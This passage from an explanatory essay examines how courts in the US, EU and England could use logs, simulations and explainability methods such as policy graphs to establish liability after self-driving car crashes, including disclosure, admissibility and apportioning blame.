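Even a speed check needs the car's position relative to the stop line, which neither recorder is required to store. Companies often keep much more than the minimum, as Uber and Tesla did, but an investigator then needs their cooperation or the power to compel it.

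### Did anyone infer the car's intentions?

In Tempe and San Francisco, the mechanistic explanation came from logs and engineers' analysis. The counterfactuals in Tempe and Santa Monica came from simulations, each run by a company with an interest in the result. When investigators needed to know a purpose, they got it from the company's statements, and none of the published findings in these cases relies on a goal inferred from how the car drove.

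The only inferred goals in the Tempe investigation were those that Uber's software assigned to other road users. It assigned a woman crossing the road the goal of continuing along a lane, which shows how an observer can infer the wrong goal by starting with the wrong list of goals.

An analyst who built a policy graph from the video could have made a similar mistake and concluded that the car intended to ignore pedestrians, when its software had never registered a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so there was plenty of data for a graph, but it probably included very few examples of someone crossing there at night with a bicycle.

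The school-bus investigation suits the method better, because the same situation recurs across a large fleet. An analyst could build one graph from drives before the repair and another from drives after it, then compare how often the cars stop for a bus and how far away they start to slow down. This would show whether the repair had changed the cars' behaviour, including on drives nobody reported. NHTSA would need Waymo's recordings of ordinary encounters with school buses, which a recorder that saves data only after a crash would not keep.

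## What stands between an explanation and proof of liability?

In the real cases so far, nobody has had to persuade a court to accept a goal that an analyst inferred from a car's driving. Suppose the cyclist in the stop-sign crash sues the robotaxi's developer and tries to do so, using an analyst's policy graph of the fleet that attributes to the car an intention to roll through the sign. The judge would first want to know how that intention is relevant to anything the cyclist must prove.

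### Does the car's goal matter to the claim?

*AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), by Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell, argues that an explanation used in a lawsuit should fit the specific facts the claimant must prove. According to Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, the paper starts from an Australian case involving expert evidence about an algorithm. It then matches explanation methods to claims for misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products.

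That case was against the hotel-comparison site Trivago. The court needed to know how the site's algorithm ranked offers and what the company's advertisements had promised. Applied to the stop-sign crash, the same approach gives:

| What the cyclist has to prove | Evidence that would help | Is the car's goal relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| The car was defective | How the car drove, how often the fleet fails, whether a safer design was available | No |
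| The developer was careless | What the engineers chose, tested and knew | Only if it leads back to the engineers' choices |
| The developer misled people | What the company promised, compared with how its cars drive | Rarely |
| The defect or carelessness caused the injury | Tests of what would have happened after a full stop | No |
| The cyclist suffered damage | Medical records and repair bills | No |

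The first row covers strict product liability, under which the reasons for a decision don't matter. Buiten and colleagues note that a court may still have to decide whether the company marketed the car as autonomous and whether the car performed as marketed.

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025), an article about healthcare, points out that American law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and information. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Tesla's rolling-stop feature worked as its engineers intended, so it had no manufacturing defect, but a claimant could still have argued that the design was defective. The claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as software that always makes a full stop, would have reduced the risk. The court compares the two designs and doesn't need to know the goal behind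 either car's actions.

A network that learned to roll through stop signs against its designers' wishes is harder to classify. The cyclist could call the behavior a manufacturing defect because it departs from the intended design. The company could reply that every car in the fleet runs the software exactly as released. The designers' intent matters to this argument, but their specifications are much better evidence of it than a policy graph.

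In a negligence case, an inferred goal is at best a lead to other evidence. If the graph shows that the cars regularly fail to brake at stop signs, the cyclist's lawyers know which test reports and emails to ask for.

### Getting the logs and the code

The developer has the driving log, the software and most of the people who understand them. In US federal courts, a process called discovery lets each side demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and question the other side's engineers under oath. Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt, but the company can ask for a protective order. The judge might, for example, let only the opposing experts read the source code, on a computer with no internet connection.

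Fraser's team wrote in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Route Fifty, 2022) that courts already have procedures for balancing commercial interests against disclosure, and that the opacity of neural networks may be the greater challenge.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in actual cases. A company argues that the claimant hasn't shown why they need the evidence, but the claimant can't show this without seeing it.

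Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one California case, the court thought the defendant could learn enough from patents, published articles and validation studies. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

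The defence in New Jersey also pointed to a rival DNA program. An audit of its code had revealed that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, which made defendants look more likely to be guilty. This choice was not visible in the published method. The equivalent for a car might be the one-second delay in Uber's braking software, which a general description of how the car perceives, predicts and plans would not reveal.

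The cyclist would probably face less difficulty than the 21 refusals suggest. Those refusals come from criminal cases in which TrueAllele's developer was typically an outside supplier, whereas the robotaxi's developer is the defendant in the cyclist's case. Cen and colleagues note that courts protect outsiders more strongly than parties to a case.

Cen and colleagues also suggest that some disputes can be avoided, because one kind of access can often replace another. The cyclist's expert may not need the code if the company will run the car's software on scenes that the expert has edited, for instance by removing the cyclist or the hedge. The expert can then find out what changes the decision while the company keeps its code secret. They propose that judges assess requests for access by their relevance, their proportionality and whether there are reasonable alternatives, with the type of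 legal claim setting the baseline.

The arrangement works only if the software from the day of the crash still exists, so the cyclist's lawyers should demand early that the company keep it. They also depend on the company to search its records honestly, as the long dispute over Tesla's crash file in Florida showed.

Even with the data, the cyclist needs someone to interpret it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a faulty touchscreen had made a driver lose control of a 2021 Tesla. The driver had offered no expert testimony, which the court held was necessary to prove a defect in complex vehicle software. Even an expert may be unable to determine the cause. In a trial over a 2019 crash, the victims' reconstruction expert told jurors he couldn't decide whether the driver or Autopilot had made the fatal turn, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs’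 expert in Tesla Autopilot trial cannot decide what caused fatal turn*.

Some claimants may never reach a public court. Advocate Magazine's *Litigating autopilot products-liability cases against Tesla* explains that Tesla buyers agree to private arbitration unless they opt out by letter within a month, although Tesla had not focused on enforcing this in individual crash cases. A robotaxi passenger who accepted an app's terms might also have to arbitrate, unlike a cyclist who has signed nothing.

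### The new European rules

The European Union's directive on defective products makes this stage easier for claimants. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, when it starts to apply, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants there would have to ask the courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. Cars sold before that date remain under the 1985 rules, and older cars that receive new driving software will probably lead to disputes.

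A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must hand over the relevant evidence it has. For the cyclist, a hospital report and a bystander's video of the car rolling through the sign might be enough. Mondaq's *Defective By Design* calls this disclosure duty the directive's most significant innovation. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets.

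A court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an explanation. A labelled timeline of what the car detected and when it braked would probably be acceptable, and the provision doesn't require the company to state the car's goal.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

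- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The second may suit the stop-sign crash best, since European approval rules already require automated cars to comply with national traffic law. The third is less certain if the company designed the car to roll through stop signs, because the company could say nothing had malfunctioned. The cyclist could still argue that such a car is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

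If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A collision with crossing traffic is a typical result of failing to stop.

A presumption also applies in technically complex cases. Suppose the company discloses everything, but the log comes from an end-to-end network that nobody can interpret. If proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult, the cyclist only has to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to rebut the presumption. An imperfect explanation, such as a policy graph that can't prove why the car rolled through the sign, might still help the cyclist show that a defect was likely.

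These rules apply to manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. A company that only operates robotaxis generally falls outside them, so a claimant who thinks the operator was careless has to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did.

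### Would a US judge admit a policy graph?

Once the cyclist's lawyers have an explanation, they need the judge's permission to present it to a jury. They first have to show that the recordings behind it are what the lawyers say they are. One way, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), is to show that the system that made the recordings produces accurate results. Critics think the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a warning in an official memo that simply abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for ordinary machine-made evidence.

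The analyst's testimony then falls under Rule 702. The party calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judges also draw on the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which lists testing, peer review, error rates, standards for using the method, and acceptance among scientists as factors, none of them decisive. Some state courts still rely mainly on whether scientists in the field generally accept the method.

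A policy graph has some strengths under these tests. The method is published, and an opposing expert can repeat the counting. Anyone can also test the forecasts on drives that the analyst held back, although the nuScenes study didn't do this.

The biggest weakness is the error rate, because the published reliability figures measure how well an attributed goal predicts the car's driving, not how often the method attributes the wrong goal. There is also no accepted standard for choosing predicates, desires or the commitment threshold, and most of the work comes from one research group.

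Whether there is enough data depends on the state the car was in. If the recordings contain 200 moments in a state and the car braked in 160 of them, the estimated probability of braking is 0.8, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.85. If they contain only five moments and the car braked in four, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about 0.28 to 0.99. That interval includes a commitment threshold of 0.5, so five moments can't reliably show whether the car has the intention. The true uncertainty is larger if several moments come from the same drive. The state just before a crash is likely to be rare, so this objection will often apply.

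US courts also generally admit evidence of other incidents only if those incidents are substantially similar to the one in dispute. The cyclist's analyst would say that moments in the same state are similar by definition. The company's lawyers could reply that the definition leaves out whether a hedge blocked the view.

The lawyers can cross-examine the analyst about all these choices, including any goals the analyst tried and dropped, but they can't question the car itself. If the company offers its own explanation, the engineer who testifies may know how the company trained the network without knowing why it rolled through this sign. The judge has to decide whether such testimony describes the actual decision or only gives a plausible account of it, which again depends on whether anyone has tested the explanation's faithfulness.

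A judge might well admit only part of the evidence. The analyst could tell the jury that the fleet failed to brake on 180 of every 1,000 approaches, because that is a count of recorded events. The claim that the car intended to ignore the sign adds little to the cyclist's case and would draw most of the objections, so the lawyers might be wise to leave it out.

### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

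Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party submits a machine's conclusions without one. For example, a developer might offer the sentence that a vision-language-action model wrote just before a crash, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian". Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would cover such evidence by requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702 whenever that rule would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

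As of December 2026, the rule is still a proposal. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The advisory committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In June 2026 the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says the advisory committee planned a small autumn conference on the draft.

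Opponents objected for different reasons. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, while the American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, thought it was too broad. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for models and algorithms. That would be awkward for the driving model's sentence, because the judge would have to decide what it means for a network to apply reliable methods reliably when the text may have had no effect on the car's path.

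The rule would matter less for policy graphs. An analyst has to choose the predicates and goals, so a lawyer would normally call the analyst to defend those choices, and Rule 702 already covers that testimony.

### A similar claim in an English court

English civil courts admit almost any relevant evidence and then decide how much weight to give it. Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues (2024), in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*, work through a hypothetical claim. A car is driving itself in the rain while its user reads a book. The car slows but hits a bollard 10 metres before roadworks, without giving any warning. The manual says not to use the self-driving feature in roadworks, and mud covers the warning signs. The insurer says the user is 80% to blame.

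Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident caused by an insured car that was driving itself, so an injured cyclist might never need an explanation of the car's decision. The user in the example needs one because the insurer disputes the claim. If the insurer's figure is accepted, the user would receive only £2,000 for a loss of £10,000.

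Pattinson and colleagues list nine questions the court might have to answer. These include whether the car was driving itself, whether it gave a warning, whether its approach to the roadworks fell within its permitted conditions, and whether a careful driver would have seen the bollard. Only two concern what the software recognised and decided, and none concerns the software's goal. Pattinson and colleagues expect the user to win the argument about the manual, because someone legally allowed to read can't be expected to watch for roadworks without a warning.

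The harder question is whether the car drove as well as a careful and competent human. The manufacturer's expert might produce a post-hoc explanation that rain made the car detect the roadworks too late. Pattinson and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to hearsay, because it is an estimate of what the software did, not a record. The comparison is a helpful warning, but it wouldn't make the explanation inadmissible, because English civil courts can admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it.

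English law also presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Pattinson and colleagues point to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software made people running branches look negligent or dishonest. The presumption could make a driving log hard to challenge, but it should give much less support to an explanation derived from the log, because a computer that works properly can still calculate a policy graph from badly chosen predicates.

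A claimant who can't afford an expert is in the worst position. Pattinson and colleagues think a court is more likely to accept the manufacturer's explanation if nobody qualified challenges it. If the system is new or unique, there may be no independent expert to hire. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 recommends that a system periodically save all the connection strengths in its neural network, so that investigators can reconstruct the network. This would help an outside expert, but the standard isn't compulsory.

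English judges have one principle that favours claimants when evidence is missing. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that if the defendant's own breach of duty made the claim hard to prove, the court will judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. This would help if a company had failed to keep data that it had a duty to keep, but not obviously if it had deleted sensor data that no rule required it to store.

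### Dividing the blame

Suppose the cyclist overcomes all these obstacles, and rerunning the software shows exactly why the car entered the junction. The mapping supplier had left out the stop sign. The developer's network failed to detect the sign in the camera images. The fleet operator had put off installing a corrected map, and a remote assistant had just approved the car's route through the junction. The cyclist was riding without lights at dusk.

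The crash might not have happened if any one of these facts had been different, so a counterfactual explanation would identify all five as causes. It would give no basis for saying that the developer is 50% to blame and the mapping supplier 20%. To divide the blame, a court has to compare how far each party fell short of its duties and how much that failure contributed to the harm. The car's goal doesn't help with this comparison, because none of the other parties had a part in choosing it.

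Wei and colleagues give a similar list for partly automated cars. The driving system may have failed, the driver may have supervised it badly or switched it on at the wrong time, roadside equipment may have sent no information about other vehicles, or the internet connection may have dropped. They warn that claimants may choose a defendant because the case against it is easier to prove, even if another party was more responsible. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016, and say one explanation is the cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity.

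The rules on who pays determine how much this matters to the cyclist. Suppose the damage is €100,000 and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 20% each to the mapping supplier and the operator (for whom the remote assistant works), and 10% to the cyclist. If each defendant pays only its own share, the cyclist has to win against all three companies to collect €90,000.

Under the new European directive, a court may reduce a manufacturer's liability for the injured person's own fault, but not because someone else also contributed. The cyclist could therefore collect the full €90,000 from the developer. The developer would then have to recover what it could from the others, and any detailed explanation of who did what would be needed in that dispute, between companies that have the data and the engineers.

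The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has concluded that duties of care will vary along the AI supply chain and depend heavily on the facts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce also thinks that providing software updates could support a finding that a developer has taken on a duty of care. A robotaxi's update history might therefore be more useful than an analysis of the car's decision, because it shows which company controlled the faulty part and when.

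### Can the cyclist win without an explanation?

American courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident alone, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and the evidence rules out other causes. A driverless car that rolls through a clearly visible stop sign in good weather may well qualify. Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey make a related argument in *Untangling AI Liability*. According to the abstract published by LexBlog, existing principles of tort law can resolve many of the problems that black-box systems seem to cause.

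Many other scholars think that AI's opacity will usually make negligence and defects impossible to prove. They conclude that companies should be strictly liable, meaning that they pay for the harm their AI causes even if no one can show a fault. In an abstract on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld describes this as the mainstream view and criticises the analysis behind it as biased towards strict liability. If a legislature adopted such a rule, the cyclist would still have to show that the car caused the injury, but not why it drove as it did.

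Defence lawyers also worry about opacity. According to an article by CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and litigation, an expert can tell the jury how much weight a system gave to some feature, but this doesn't settle whether the car should have stopped. In the article's view, claimants can simply point to the harm and the company's inability to explain it, which leaves the defence to prove that the car was reasonably safe. The dismissal of the Tesla touchscreen case shows that this view is too pessimistic about US courts, at least before a case reaches a jury. It better describes what the new European presumptions could do.

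A manufacturer facing such a presumption would need an explanation more than the cyclist would. To rebut it, the manufacturer might show that a hidden cyclist came out so late that no car would have had time to react, even with a full stop. It would have to support this with logs and simulations, and the cyclist's experts could ask for the same data. A goal inferred from the car's behaviour would be weak rebuttal evidence, because a car that "intended" to drive safely may still have been less safe than people are entitled to expect.

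Martins and Padovan are more optimistic. They argue that courts could use explanation methods to decide AI liability cases under existing law until legislators create special rules. This is plausible for a modular car whose log shows which component failed. For an end-to-end network, it would require much more reliable explanation methods than those tested so far.

Explainability could also become part of the test for a defect. Buiten and colleagues suggest that a claimant's case would be stronger if the company could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. Causation would be difficult to show, however, because the cyclist was injured by the car's failure to stop, which would have happened even if its decisions had been perfectly explainable. The argument is stronger if a design that was easier to inspect would have led the company to find the fault during testing. Otherwise, a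 rule of evidence that counts missing explanations against the company seems more natural than calling the car defective.

### Do liability rules encourage explainable systems?

Wei and colleagues analyse how liability affects the demand for explanations in medicine. In their first case, a doctor receives a diagnosis from an AI system that gives no reasons. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *L* the cost to the doctor of bearing full liability, and *S* the doctor's share if the doctor follows a wrong diagnosis. The expected costs are:

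agreeing: (1 − *p*) × *S*

disagreeing: *p* × *L*

Suppose full liability costs a doctor €100,000 and shared liability costs €50,000. If a system is right only 40% of the time, the doctor's expected cost is €30,000 for agreeing with it and €40,000 for disagreeing, so it is legally safer to follow a system that is usually wrong. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves at the patient's expense.

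In their second case, the system explains its diagnosis well enough for the doctor to check it, and the doctor bears full liability for a wrong decision. Checking pays off only if the doctor is diligent enough. They measure diligence from 0 to 1, and the minimum is

(1 − *p* × *E*) / ((1 − *p*) × *E* + 1 − *p* × *E*)

where *E* is how explainable the system is, also from 0 to 1. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the minimum diligence is about 0.93 when *E* is 0.2 and 0.81 when *E* is 0.5, but only 0.5 when the system is perfectly explainable. Good explanations therefore make it worthwhile for more doctors to think for themselves. They also move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, which gives the manufacturer a reason to provide them.

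The formulas are assumptions that Wei and colleagues didn't test on doctors. They apply even less directly to driving, because a driver supervising Autopilot may have only a second or two to judge an explanation, and a robotaxi has no supervising human to take over the liability. On this reasoning, makers of driver-assistance systems would gain the most from explanations, because they could blame a driver who ignored one, an advantage robotaxi companies wouldn't have.

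Their warning about incorrect explanations applies better to cars. They argue that the manufacturer could be solely liable if an explanation doesn't match what the system did and this misleads a careful doctor. Suppose a supervised car displays "Stopping for stop sign", then rolls through the junction and hits a cyclist. The driver might reasonably have braked a moment later because of the message, which would make the explanation one of the causes of the crash. The cyclist's lawyers would want a record of exactly what the screen displayed.

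A robotaxi company has mixed incentives to study its own fleet. The results could later be used to prove that it should have foreseen a crash, so its lawyers might prefer that the engineers never build a policy graph. But under the European directive, failing to disclose relevant evidence leads to a presumption of defect, and a company that has kept little data will struggle to rebut any presumption. The directive penalises withholding existing evidence more clearly than never producing an explanation, so regulators who want companies to study their fleets would probably have to require it.
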